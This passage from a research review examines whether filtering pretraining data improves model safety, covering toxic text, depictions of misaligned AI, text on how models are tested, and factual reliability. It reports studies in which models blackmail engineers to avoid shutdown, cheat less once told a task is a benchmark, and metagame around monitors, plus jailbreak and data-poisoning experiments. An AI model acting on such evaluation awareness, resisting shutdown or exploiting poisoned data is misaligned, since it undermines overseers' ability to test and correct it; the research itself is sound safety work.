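| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

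Before any correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic than the other model, although supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either model. With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data and shrank when the researchers added more.

The strong-steering row overstates the benefit of toxic pretraining data, because strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model. It raised that model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, and the C4 model's from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering, where its loss was 2.85, and the C4 model under strong steering. At these similar losses, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts*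 (14.3 versus 13.3).

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82 percent for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 percent for the C4 model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

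These results don't imply that developers of large models should stop filtering. Mendu and colleagues' audit found toxic pages in C4 too, so even the "clean" model was trained on some. The best model in Li and colleagues' experiment was trained on only about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If toxic pages make up nearly 600 billion tokens of FineWeb, as Mendu's audit suggests, a filter that caught 90 percent of them would leave about 60 billion. The filtered data would still include far more toxic text than that model's training data did, though as a much smaller share. The experiment varied the amount and the share together, so it can't show which one matters. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right proportion by experiment.

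### A filtered model beside an annotated one

Minder and colleagues compared filtering with adding moral commentary. They had a language model write first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant judges a document by a "constitution" of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and privacy. They inserted these comments into about 10 percent of the training documents. The SafeLM classifier rated half of the annotated text harmful and half harmless. They hoped that later training would attach the chatbot's identity to this assistant's values.

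The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the unfiltered corpus and another on a filtered version. Three more trained on the comments, one throughout pretraining, one only in its final stage, and one at both times. All five were then instruction-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which were about safety.

To train the filtered model, the researchers masked the loss on documents with a harm score of 3 or more instead of deleting them. This had nearly the same effect as deletion, because each of these documents was in its own training sequence and the model couldn't use it as context for predicting other text.

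ConstitutionEval tests a model's values with 678 scenarios, each offering four actions, one of which follows the constitution. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the unfiltered model chose correctly 26 percent of the time, the filtered model 30 percent, and the model with comments throughout 37 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The four-point difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is about 27 questions, so it is weak evidence that filtering helped.

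The 3-billion-parameter model trained with comments throughout pretraining scored 66.7 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for the unfiltered model. The comments also reduced the share of risky choices in a separate set of moral dilemmas by 18.2 percentage points. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does not report such an improvement for filtering. On eight sets of jailbreaks and direct harmful requests, all three models trained with comments resisted better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model.

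The researchers also compared each 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of 16 values with a ranking that Claude Fable 5 derived from the constitution. The filtered model, the unfiltered one and the one that saw comments only at the end matched the order of 28 to 32 percent of the pairs, compared with 65 and 75 percent for the two that saw comments from the start. With only 16 values, none of these figures differs reliably from the 50 percent expected by chance, but filtering evidently did not shift priorities the way comments from the start did.

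Instruction tuning had a larger effect on jailbreaks than any of the changes to pretraining. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, attacks on the five models succeeded between 13.9 and 19.4 percent of the time when the instruction data contained answers the researchers had rewritten, so filtering can have made a difference of at most 5.5 points. With the original answers, the range was 35.1 to 43.7 percent.

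An earlier *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* post on LessWrong, about a 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, went further and stated that filtering consistently made models less safe. A reader objected that the difference from the unfiltered model was not statistically significant. The reader noted that on one test, which disguises requests with persuasive language, attacks succeeded about 6 percent of the time against the filtered model and never against the unfiltered one. The later paper used 50 prompts for this test, so 6 percent would be three prompts. The researchers agreed that the safety tests were too easy to separate the models well, and defended only the narrower claim that filtering had no apparent benefit.

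### When to intervene

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines when developers should add refusals, rewritten pages and tags to the training data. Its five authors, who all worked on SafeLM, used SafeLM's data to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on pages considered safe until the researchers added the safety material, after 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of training. The 100 percent model therefore trained without any safety material, on filtered data alone.

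With ordinary text generation, the safest models before and after instruction tuning began receiving the material after 20 or 60 percent of training. The filtered model was the least safe before instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics problems, starting at 20 percent gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training worked best on ordinary harmful requests, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But under GCG attacks, the SafeBeam models that had started at 20 or 60 percent resisted much better.

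Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language before it can learn safety lessons. They acknowledge that models that started on safety material earlier also saw more of it, which complicates the comparison. But the earliest start was not always best, so the amount of material can't fully explain the results.

They present the filtered model's poor result as agreeing with earlier findings that removing harmful text can backfire, but it is weaker support than it appears because none of the four models they compare was trained on raw data. The experiment shows that adding refusals and rewritten pages to a filtered corpus helps, but not that the filtered corpus was worse than the unfiltered one. The filtered model also scored 6.0 percent on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 12.7 percent for the model that had the safety material from the start. Rewritten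 pages may have restored some facts that the filter removed, although the model that started receiving safety material at the 60 percent mark did no better than the filtered one.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also suggests that the best time to add comments depends on the goal. Adding them throughout pretraining changed the 3-billion-parameter models' choices in moral dilemmas, while adding them only in the final stage did not. For resistance to jailbreaks, adding them only in the final stage worked at least as well as adding them throughout.

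That resistance did not last in any of the models. When Minder and colleagues trained them on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier instruction tuning brought the rate back to about 2 percent. If a developer controls any further training, adding such examples is much less work than rebuilding the pretraining corpus.

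### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering kept biology knowledge out of O'Brien and colleagues' models, but it did not make SafeLM refuse more reliably. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without that part can't easily acquire it elsewhere. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge, and the researchers suggest that a model may need to understand these behaviours to avoid them.

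They also tested several of Maini and colleagues' SafeLM models. Versions trained on filtered text did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than those trained on unfiltered text, and prompts containing worked examples of compliance could get past their safeguards. This fits the hypothesis, but it isn't independent of the original result because it reuses the same models.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without 4chan posts was less toxic on both tests before correction, so leaving out toxic text did reduce the model's propensity for toxicity. Its disadvantage appeared only after correction. A toxicity filter may therefore work as intended for a base model that people use without further training. The argument that a model needs to know toxicity to avoid it applies mainly to models that developers go on to train or steer.

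Rathi and Radford's medical models fit this pattern less well. The model trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, apparently by detecting unfamiliar words. Detecting unfamiliar words would probably not help a model refuse a request to write a threatening letter, because the request may not contain any. Whether a model needs examples of a subject to refuse requests about it may therefore depend on how distinctive the subject's vocabulary is.

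The experiments differ in their tests as well as in what they filter out. Biology exams measure whether a model has certain facts, while attack success rates measure whether it recognises a harmful request, refuses it and keeps refusing under pressure. O'Brien and colleagues did not instruction-tune their models, whereas most of the attack tests used models already trained to refuse. Deleting a violent web page removes one example of violence, but it doesn't give the model an example of refusing a request. This difference in what the researchers measured could explain some of the contrast between knowledge and propensity.

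### Whether the classifiers were too poor

A simpler explanation for the disappointing results is that the filters did not remove the right documents. The reader who questioned the LessWrong post suggested this. Minder and colleagues replied that the SafeLM classifier catches a large majority of toxic text but is far from perfect, and their later audit found that its precision was low. O'Brien and colleagues regard building better classifiers as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

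Low precision alone does not convincingly explain Minder and colleagues' result, because O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist also discarded plenty of harmless text and still suppressed biology knowledge. Low recall would matter more, as it did in Roland and colleagues' experiment with unlabelled data. Minder and colleagues' audit did not measure recall, so their filtered model is weak evidence against filtering in general.

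The explanation fits the SafeLM experiment less well. The combined classifiers there found 95 percent of the pages that the labelling model had scored 1 or higher, so unless the labels were badly wrong, the main problem is unlikely to be that the filter left in too much harmful text. It more plausibly removed too much ordinary text, which a more precise classifier could avoid.

Li and colleagues knew which text came from 4chan, so their main comparison didn't need a learned filter. Even with this nearly perfect label, the model trained without the posts was harder to correct. This is the best evidence that some of the problem comes from removing toxic text and not from the classifiers. But it covers only one forum, one small model size and mostly one kind of harm. When steering reduced general language ability equally in both models, the advantage of the model trained with the posts nearly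 disappeared on one of the two tests.

To separate the explanations, researchers could use one corpus in which people had checked samples of both the flagged and the unflagged documents. They would train one model with only the most severe pages removed, one with all harmful pages removed, and one with an equal number of random pages removed, then give every model the same instruction tuning. If even the model trained without the most severe pages complied with more attacks than the one trained without random pages, poor classification could no longer explain the result.

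## Training experiments that remove text about misaligned AI

A pretraining corpus contains novels in which computers turn on their makers, news stories about chatbots that misbehaved, and safety research on how a future system might deceive people. These texts depict misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users would not want. Most of them are neither toxic nor dangerous by the standards of the earlier filters. The worry is that a model learns from them how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way.

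In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) argued that a powerful model trained to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by having it play the part of one, and the model learns that part from text about AI in its pretraining data. In tests Anthropic described, which used fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic did not know at first what caused such failures. One possible cause is training on stories about machines that resist being switched off.

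A separate concern is that the corpus also contains descriptions of how companies train and test their models. A model that has learned what a safety test looks like could behave well whenever it recognises one, so its results would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The two concerns call for removing different texts, since a novel about a murderous computer doesn't describe any company's tests, and an account of a benchmark may not depict an AI doing anything wrong.

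### Four models with different reading about AI

The main evidence on the first concern comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), which compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of the web corpus DCLM, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. The unfiltered model starts from the unfiltered checkpoint of the *Deep Ignorance* study, whose leader, O'Brien, also co-wrote *Alignment Pretraining*.

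The researchers made the filtered model by removing text about AI from the pretraining and midtraining data with a blocklist, not a learned classifier. One part of the blocklist covered general discussion of AI, and the other covered negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

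The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One received documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action, and the other received ones in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well. Several language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

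To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on texts about AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Each model answered every question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

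Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents were written around them, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents, so they test whether what a model learned from the documents carries over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

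| Training text | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered by blocklist | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The unfiltered model's rate of 45 percent is close to the 50 percent that random choice would give, so it does not indicate a strong tendency to misbehave. The filtered model chose the aligned action clearly more often, and the model with the positive documents nearly always did.

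### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Tice and colleagues found that filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding positive documents lowered it by 36 and 34 points. Doing both had about the same effect as adding the positive documents alone.

The comparison somewhat favours the positive documents, because their writers worked from the article questions, while the blocklist was made without them. Testing on the textbook questions removes much of this advantage, but not all of it, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format. A model that learned a simple rule such as "pick the option in which the AI defers to people" would score higher on either set.

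It is also unclear whether depictions of misaligned AI caused the unfiltered model's higher rate. Adding about 5.5 billion tokens of them left the rate on the textbook questions at 40 percent, whereas the filter cut it to 22 percent. Perhaps the corpus already contained so many that more made little difference. But the filter also removed most neutral and favourable text about AI, and a model trained on little text about AI may answer as a decent person would. To test whether the negative depictions were the cause, researchers would need to train a model with only those removed.

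Each model in the table comes from a single training run, which took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. The published margins of error cover differences between question formats, not between runs. Tice and colleagues cite other work suggesting that training is fairly stable from one run to the next. Differences of 14 or 18 points are therefore probably not all noise, though their exact size is uncertain.

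All four models then received the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the article questions. The model trained with the positive documents did so 9 percent of the time, and the filtered model did substantially worse than that.

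Before post-training, the model with documents about misaligned AI had the highest rate of the four models on the article questions, but afterwards its rate was lower than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct later, which is also how Li and colleagues explained their 4chan results. If so, a filter that improves the base model could also make bad behaviour harder to correct in post-training. However, the safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, and more examples about deception or power-seeking might have narrowed all of these gaps.

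Adding documents also has the practical advantage that developers can try it on an existing model, whereas filtering the main corpus means pretraining again. The researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from positive documents. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. However, filtering reduced general ability less in this experiment. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 48 percent with the filter and to between 45 and 47 percent with the positive documents.

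A test on a more capable model gives reason to doubt that these effects last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, using about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One version received the aligned documents, another the misaligned ones and a third neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

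On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On five of seven more varied chat tests, the version trained on misaligned documents scored about the same as the one trained on aligned documents, and on a sixth it scored better. Both matched or beat the version trained without such documents on all seven. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

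OpenAI did not train a filtered model, and it added the documents late and in small amounts, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from filtering the whole corpus. But it does weaken the case for filtering, because developers have less to gain from removing stories about misaligned AI if those stories don't make a capable model behave worse in realistic tests and sometimes go with better behaviour. OpenAI's researchers guess that both kinds of document made alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily.

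### What a classifier would have to distinguish

Nobody seems to have published a pretraining experiment that used a learned classifier to remove text about misaligned AI. The blocklist result is only a rough guide to what such a classifier could do, because a blocklist detects pages about AI, whereas the classifier would be meant to detect how a page portrays AI.

The rubric for such a filter is hard to write. Many pages mention AI only in passing, such as phone reviews and job advertisements, and these are easy to keep. Fiction about rebellious machines, news about real incidents and safety research are harder to judge. HarmFormer's labels would keep a news report or a research paper because its writer doesn't endorse the harm, but that principle may be wrong here. A paper on deceptive AI may describe the deception in more convincing detail than any novel. If models learn from the depiction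 itself, the paper could teach deception even though its writer disapproves of it, but if they learn which behaviour the writer presents as right, the paper is harmless or even useful. No experiment has separated these possibilities, so a developer would have to guess which one to design the rubric around.

The most useful documents might also be the easiest to remove by mistake. Tice and colleagues' positive documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. One example that OpenAI prints is a story about an AI monitor in a data centre that must choose between deception and truth, and stays honest. The story uses the same vocabulary as one about a scheming machine but ends differently. FastText would probably miss this difference, as would a classifier like SafeLM's that scores a page in chunks. A filter for this criterion needs to score the whole story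 at once.

Removing too much text about AI would leave a model knowing little about the subject, which would make it less useful to a programmer building a machine learning system or a researcher looking for deception in another model. The seven benchmarks hardly test for this, since they mostly cover general knowledge, school science, mathematics and following instructions. Tice and colleagues also point out that their filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations, so it probably didn't know why deception by an AI matters.

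A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that filtering would directly make a model more aligned but indirectly make it less aligned. The reader's example was that models can become misaligned when an action means something different to them than it does to people. A model that had never read what people think about AI might be more prone to such misreadings. If this conjecture is right, the effect would not show up in a test with two labelled options, one of them plainly the decent choice.

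Tice and colleagues suggest that developers add positive examples, put existing text about misalignment into context, and remove only especially harmful material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Those discussions could help a model work out when someone is reading its reasoning.

### Hiding how models are tested

In November 2026, Cameron Tice, posting as Cam, developed that last idea into a proposal on LessWrong, *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026). Tice suggested that when companies pretrain a model that could be dangerous, they leave out text explaining how particular tests and training environments work and how people oversee the model. Tice argues that such a filter would be technically feasible and might help people keep catching alignment failures in the short term.

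Filtering could also make "metagaming" less useful. This is OpenAI's broad term for behaviour such as following instructions because a monitor might catch a violation. A model can metagame without being sure that it is being tested. Tice gives two examples. GLM-5.3 reasoned, without being prompted to, about how its actions in training could shape its later behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, strengthens some behaviours over others. Models presumably learn about GRPO from the kind of technical papers and posts that the filter would remove.

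Other recent observations suggest that the problem is real. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked a choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

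In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment shows a limit of the proposal to filter pretraining data, because a filter can't remove a clue that is in the prompt.

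The closest experimental support comes from Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They fine-tuned three models on about 106 million tokens of synthetic text describing seven typical features of evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholders and unusually broad access to systems. The text did not include particular test questions.

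The effect was large in two of the models. Nemotron, which has 49 billion parameters, refused 30.7 percent of the harmful tasks in one benchmark, up from 9.7 percent. In the test that includes blackmail, its rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7 to 2.8 percent. Qwen-3's rate in that test fell from 37.0 to 8.8 percent, while the rate for a copy trained on random web pages rose to 41.7 percent. Much of the improvement remained when the researchers counted only responses in which the model never mentioned being tested, though a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

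The third model, GLM 4.7 Flash, fits the pattern less well. Training on random web pages lowered its rate of harmful actions to 8.0 percent, about as much as training on text about evaluations did (8.3 percent), and the evaluation text made it refuse fewer harmful tasks. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests after the training, 12.2 percent instead of 4.5, so part of its change may come from general caution. Since every measurement was a benchmark, the experiment can't show whether the models became safer only in tests. Deckenbach and colleagues nevertheless recommend filtering documents about evaluation methods from pretraining corpora, though they did not test such filtering.

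Tice acknowledges that the proposal rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and says that Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is now running experiments. Text about benchmarks, training methods and monitoring tools may be a better target for filtering than stories about bad AI, since the names of these things form a specialised vocabulary, much like the virology terms in O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist.

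The main argument against the proposal is that the same knowledge is useful. A model that has never read about evaluations can't easily help researchers design better ones or check another company's results. Researchers could put the relevant papers in the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made good use of information they were given, but a deployed agent with a search tool could find those papers too. Tice also mentions routing as an alternative to filtering. A company could use the methods of Shilov's and Roland's groups to confine such knowledge to a removable part of the network and keep that part only for internal research.

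Filtering at least leaves the papers available to people. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses a more drastic option, not publishing new threat models, so that they never enter a training set. It concedes that researchers outside the major laboratories would know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously, and that those groups would lose the benefit of public discussion.

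### Why traits survive filtering in fine-tuning

A model might also learn to recognise tests from training that contains no explicit mention of them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run meant to reduce scheming. His team removed every example in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated, but this awareness still increased during training.

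Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in June 2026 in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The paper examines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, usually written by another model called the teacher. Removing the answers that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the trained model. The team studied three traits of Gemini models: expressing distress when repeatedly told they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

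The researchers considered seven explanations, including these four. The remaining answers might contain traces of the trait too faint for a filter to catch. They might transmit the trait through "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from unrelated text when both started from the same weights. The student might infer what sort of assistant would write the remaining answers, and that assistant might have the trait too. Or data identifying the model as Gemini might elicit a Gemini character learned in pretraining.

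The prompts could also be responsible. They might not cover the situation in the test, so that the model behaves as it learned to in pretraining, or certain prompts might produce odd behaviour whatever the answers are. The seventh possibility is that pretraining fixes the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would prevent it.

To narrow these down, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts used for the open model Olmo 3, varying only which model wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. The answers mattered more than the prompts for these two traits. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same weights. Distress depended on the prompts and hardly at all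 on which model wrote the answers.

The team then looked for small groups of prompts responsible for a trait. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when the team replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts or dropped the prompts. This resembles the results for SafeLM and *Alignment Pretraining*, where supplying better examples did more than removing bad ones.

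Filtering might well work differently in pretraining. In the fine-tuning experiment, one model with the trait had written every answer that remained after filtering, so any of them could carry traces of the trait. Millions of people wrote the web, and most pages have nothing to do with how an AI behaves. A fine-tuned model can also fall back on what it learned in pretraining, which a pretraining filter changes. Tice and colleagues' blocklist did lower the misalignment rate, so removal helped at least somewhat in pretraining.

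Some of the explanations would still apply to pretraining. Mild hints of a trait are as hard to detect on a web page as in a chatbot's answer, and a model could infer a character from many stories even after the most explicit ones are removed. The web also contains a growing amount of text written by chatbots, so a crawl may include many pages by a single model. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-related traits to the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning, but does not extend the claim to other models. A pretraining filter might therefore still affect the finished assistant. But the DeepMind team does not yet know which of the remaining examples pass on a trait, so developers can't yet write a rubric to filter them out.

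## Evidence on filtering for factual reliability

A filter for factual reliability would drop pages that present false statements as true. This is probably the hardest criterion for a classifier, because a false page can be fluent, well organised and educational in tone. Compare two versions of the same short paragraph:

Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air pressure is lower, so pasta takes longer to cook there.

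> Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, because the air pressure is lower there. Pasta therefore takes less time to cook at high altitude.

Only the first is true. They have the same structure and tone, and each gives a cause and a practical consequence, as a good teacher would. A classifier that scores style would rate them equally, and an embedding model would probably give them nearly the same vectors.

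A small classifier that sees only the text therefore has to rely on a page's style, topic or apparent source. These clues are somewhat useful, since much misinformation concerns a few familiar subjects. HarmFormer's "ideological harm" label probably depends on these clues. But a page's style can change while its claims stay the same, as in the experiment with Wikipedia-style rewriting.

A large labelling model would catch the mistake about boiling water, because the correct version appears many times in its training data. It would do worse on the dose of a rare drug or on last week's news. Distillation adds another problem, because a small model can learn to recognise an insult from examples but can't reproduce a label that depends on physics unless it has learned the relevant physics.

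Tests provide an outside check on code. The nearest equivalent for prose is a reference work, but someone has to find one that covers the claim and is accurate.

### Rating the source

The simplest approach is to rate whole websites instead of individual pages. This takes very little compute and can remove sites with a record of publishing falsehoods, but it misses errors on reliable sites and discards accurate pages on unreliable ones.

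A website can also carry text that its owners didn't write. Under a simple source rating, a false comment below a reputable newspaper's article would get the newspaper's score. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that attackers could plant text in pretraining corpora through public discussion areas on other people's pages. They developed HalfLife, a method for estimating whether planted text survives crawling and curation.

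A developer can go further and use only a few trusted sources. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The largest model trained on it has 13 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active at a time. When the researchers asked it about subjects from those articles, 82 percent of the facts they could check were correct. OLMoE, a model trained on web data with a similar number of active parameters, scored 83 percent after training on about a hundred times as many tokens.

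On subjects outside the chosen articles, the PleIAs model's score fell to 62 percent, while OLMoE's stayed at 81 percent. Trusted sources therefore gave good accuracy on the subjects they covered but helped much less elsewhere. The two models differ in much besides the reliability of their sources, so this comparison isn't a test of filtering.

### Scores for integrity and correctness

Some multi-property classifiers have labels that sound like measures of truth but aren't. Idahl and colleagues label 18 properties, including "content integrity", which their rubric defines as completeness and technical quality. A page loses marks for a missing ending or garbled characters, so a complete and readable hoax would get the top label. The rubric comes closest to assessing truth under "content quality", where "questionable information" is one sign of a poor page, alongside grammatical errors and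 confusing organisation.

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring factual reliability in *Essential-Web v1.0*. They labelled 23.6 billion web pages in twelve categories, including "technical correctness", which runs from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". This label still mixes truth with presentation, because a "highly correct" page should have clear explanations and precise definitions as well as few errors.

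Hojel and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to produce labels and trained a half-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. They used a version of kappa to measure how well each model agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On random web pages, the larger model's kappa for technical correctness was 0.52, its lowest across the twelve categories, while the smaller model's was 0.72.

A model one sixty-fourth the size of its teacher is unlikely to be better at judging correctness. More plausibly, it learned the broad cues on which all these models agree, such as a scientific subject and a confident technical style, but not the teacher's less predictable judgments about particular statements. Agreement between models can't show whether this explanation is right. Hojel and colleagues also had six people label 1,150 pages, but in four other categories, and they didn't compare the correctness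 labels with known facts.

They trained models on text selected partly by this label. A 2.3-billion-parameter model was trained first on 320 billion tokens of DCLM, the quality-filtered web corpus, and then on 80 billion tokens of the text under test. The medical filter required a label of "highly correct" or better and also set conditions on subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. The table gives average scores on five sets of medical questions.

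| Text used for the last 80 billion tokens | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| More DCLM | 37.2 |
| Pages that passed the medical filter | 37.0 |
| Pages that passed both the medical filter and DCLM's quality classifier | 40.4 |

The combination beat either filter alone. But selecting medical pages should help on medical exams even if some of the pages are wrong, and Hojel and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on data filtered by every condition except correctness. Exam scores also don't show how often a model repeats falsehoods. Developers have nevertheless begun to use the label. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* describes using the same small classifier to select text for correctness.

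### Checking claims against references

Checking each claim comes closest to measuring truth. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), an early example by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, proposed rating web pages by how accurate their facts were instead of by the links pointing to them. Software extracted simple facts from each page, such as a person's nationality.

The software that extracts facts from pages also makes mistakes. If it misreads one statement in five, a page without errors can look only 80 percent accurate. Dong and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the software's mistakes and the pages' own mistakes together. They applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and rated 119 million pages. The method suits facts that fit in a database, and pages of advice or argument may contain few of those.

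References also leave many claims undecided. *It's All Training* used a language model to split chatbot answers into single facts and compare them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Across the twelve models tested, the article neither supported nor contradicted between 44 and 73 percent of the facts. A filter for web pages would have the same problem, and would usually have to find the relevant article first. It would have to either keep the undecided claims or discard a great deal of true text.

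A false claim can also contain a correct number. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. A checker that looked for "183" in the police statement would find it. To catch the error, it would have to compare the arrests claimed in the posts with the legal action described in the statement.

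### What false training text does to a model

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model pretrained on text filtered by a factuality classifier states fewer falsehoods than one pretrained on the unfiltered text. Researchers have instead deliberately added false text to training data and measured the damage. Their results show how much damage a perfect filter might prevent, but not how well a real one would work.

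The best-known example is *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), in which Alber and colleagues replaced part of the Pile, an open training corpus, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens made models more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Clinicians judged the statements without knowing which model had written them.

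If so little misinformation is enough, a filter needs very high recall. If 0.1 percent of a corpus is medical misinformation and a filter catches 90 percent of it, the remaining 0.01 percent is still ten times the 0.001 percent used in the experiment. The comparison is rough, because Alber and colleagues targeted specific medical topics, while misinformation on the web is spread over many subjects that accurate pages usually cover too.

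The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Alber and colleagues had more success detecting harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. This method caught 91.9 percent of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent, which implies a precision of about 80 percent. The result is good evidence for claim checking in a field that has such a database. But they tested the method on the models' outputs rather than on training data, and its precision would probably be lower on a corpus in which harmful claims are rarer.

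Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment comes closer to a test of filtering, although it further trained an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They mixed 100 passages into about 256,000 tokens of other text. The passages were the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text on other subjects, which is roughly what a perfect filter would leave. They trained three models on each mix and asked each model for twelve summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

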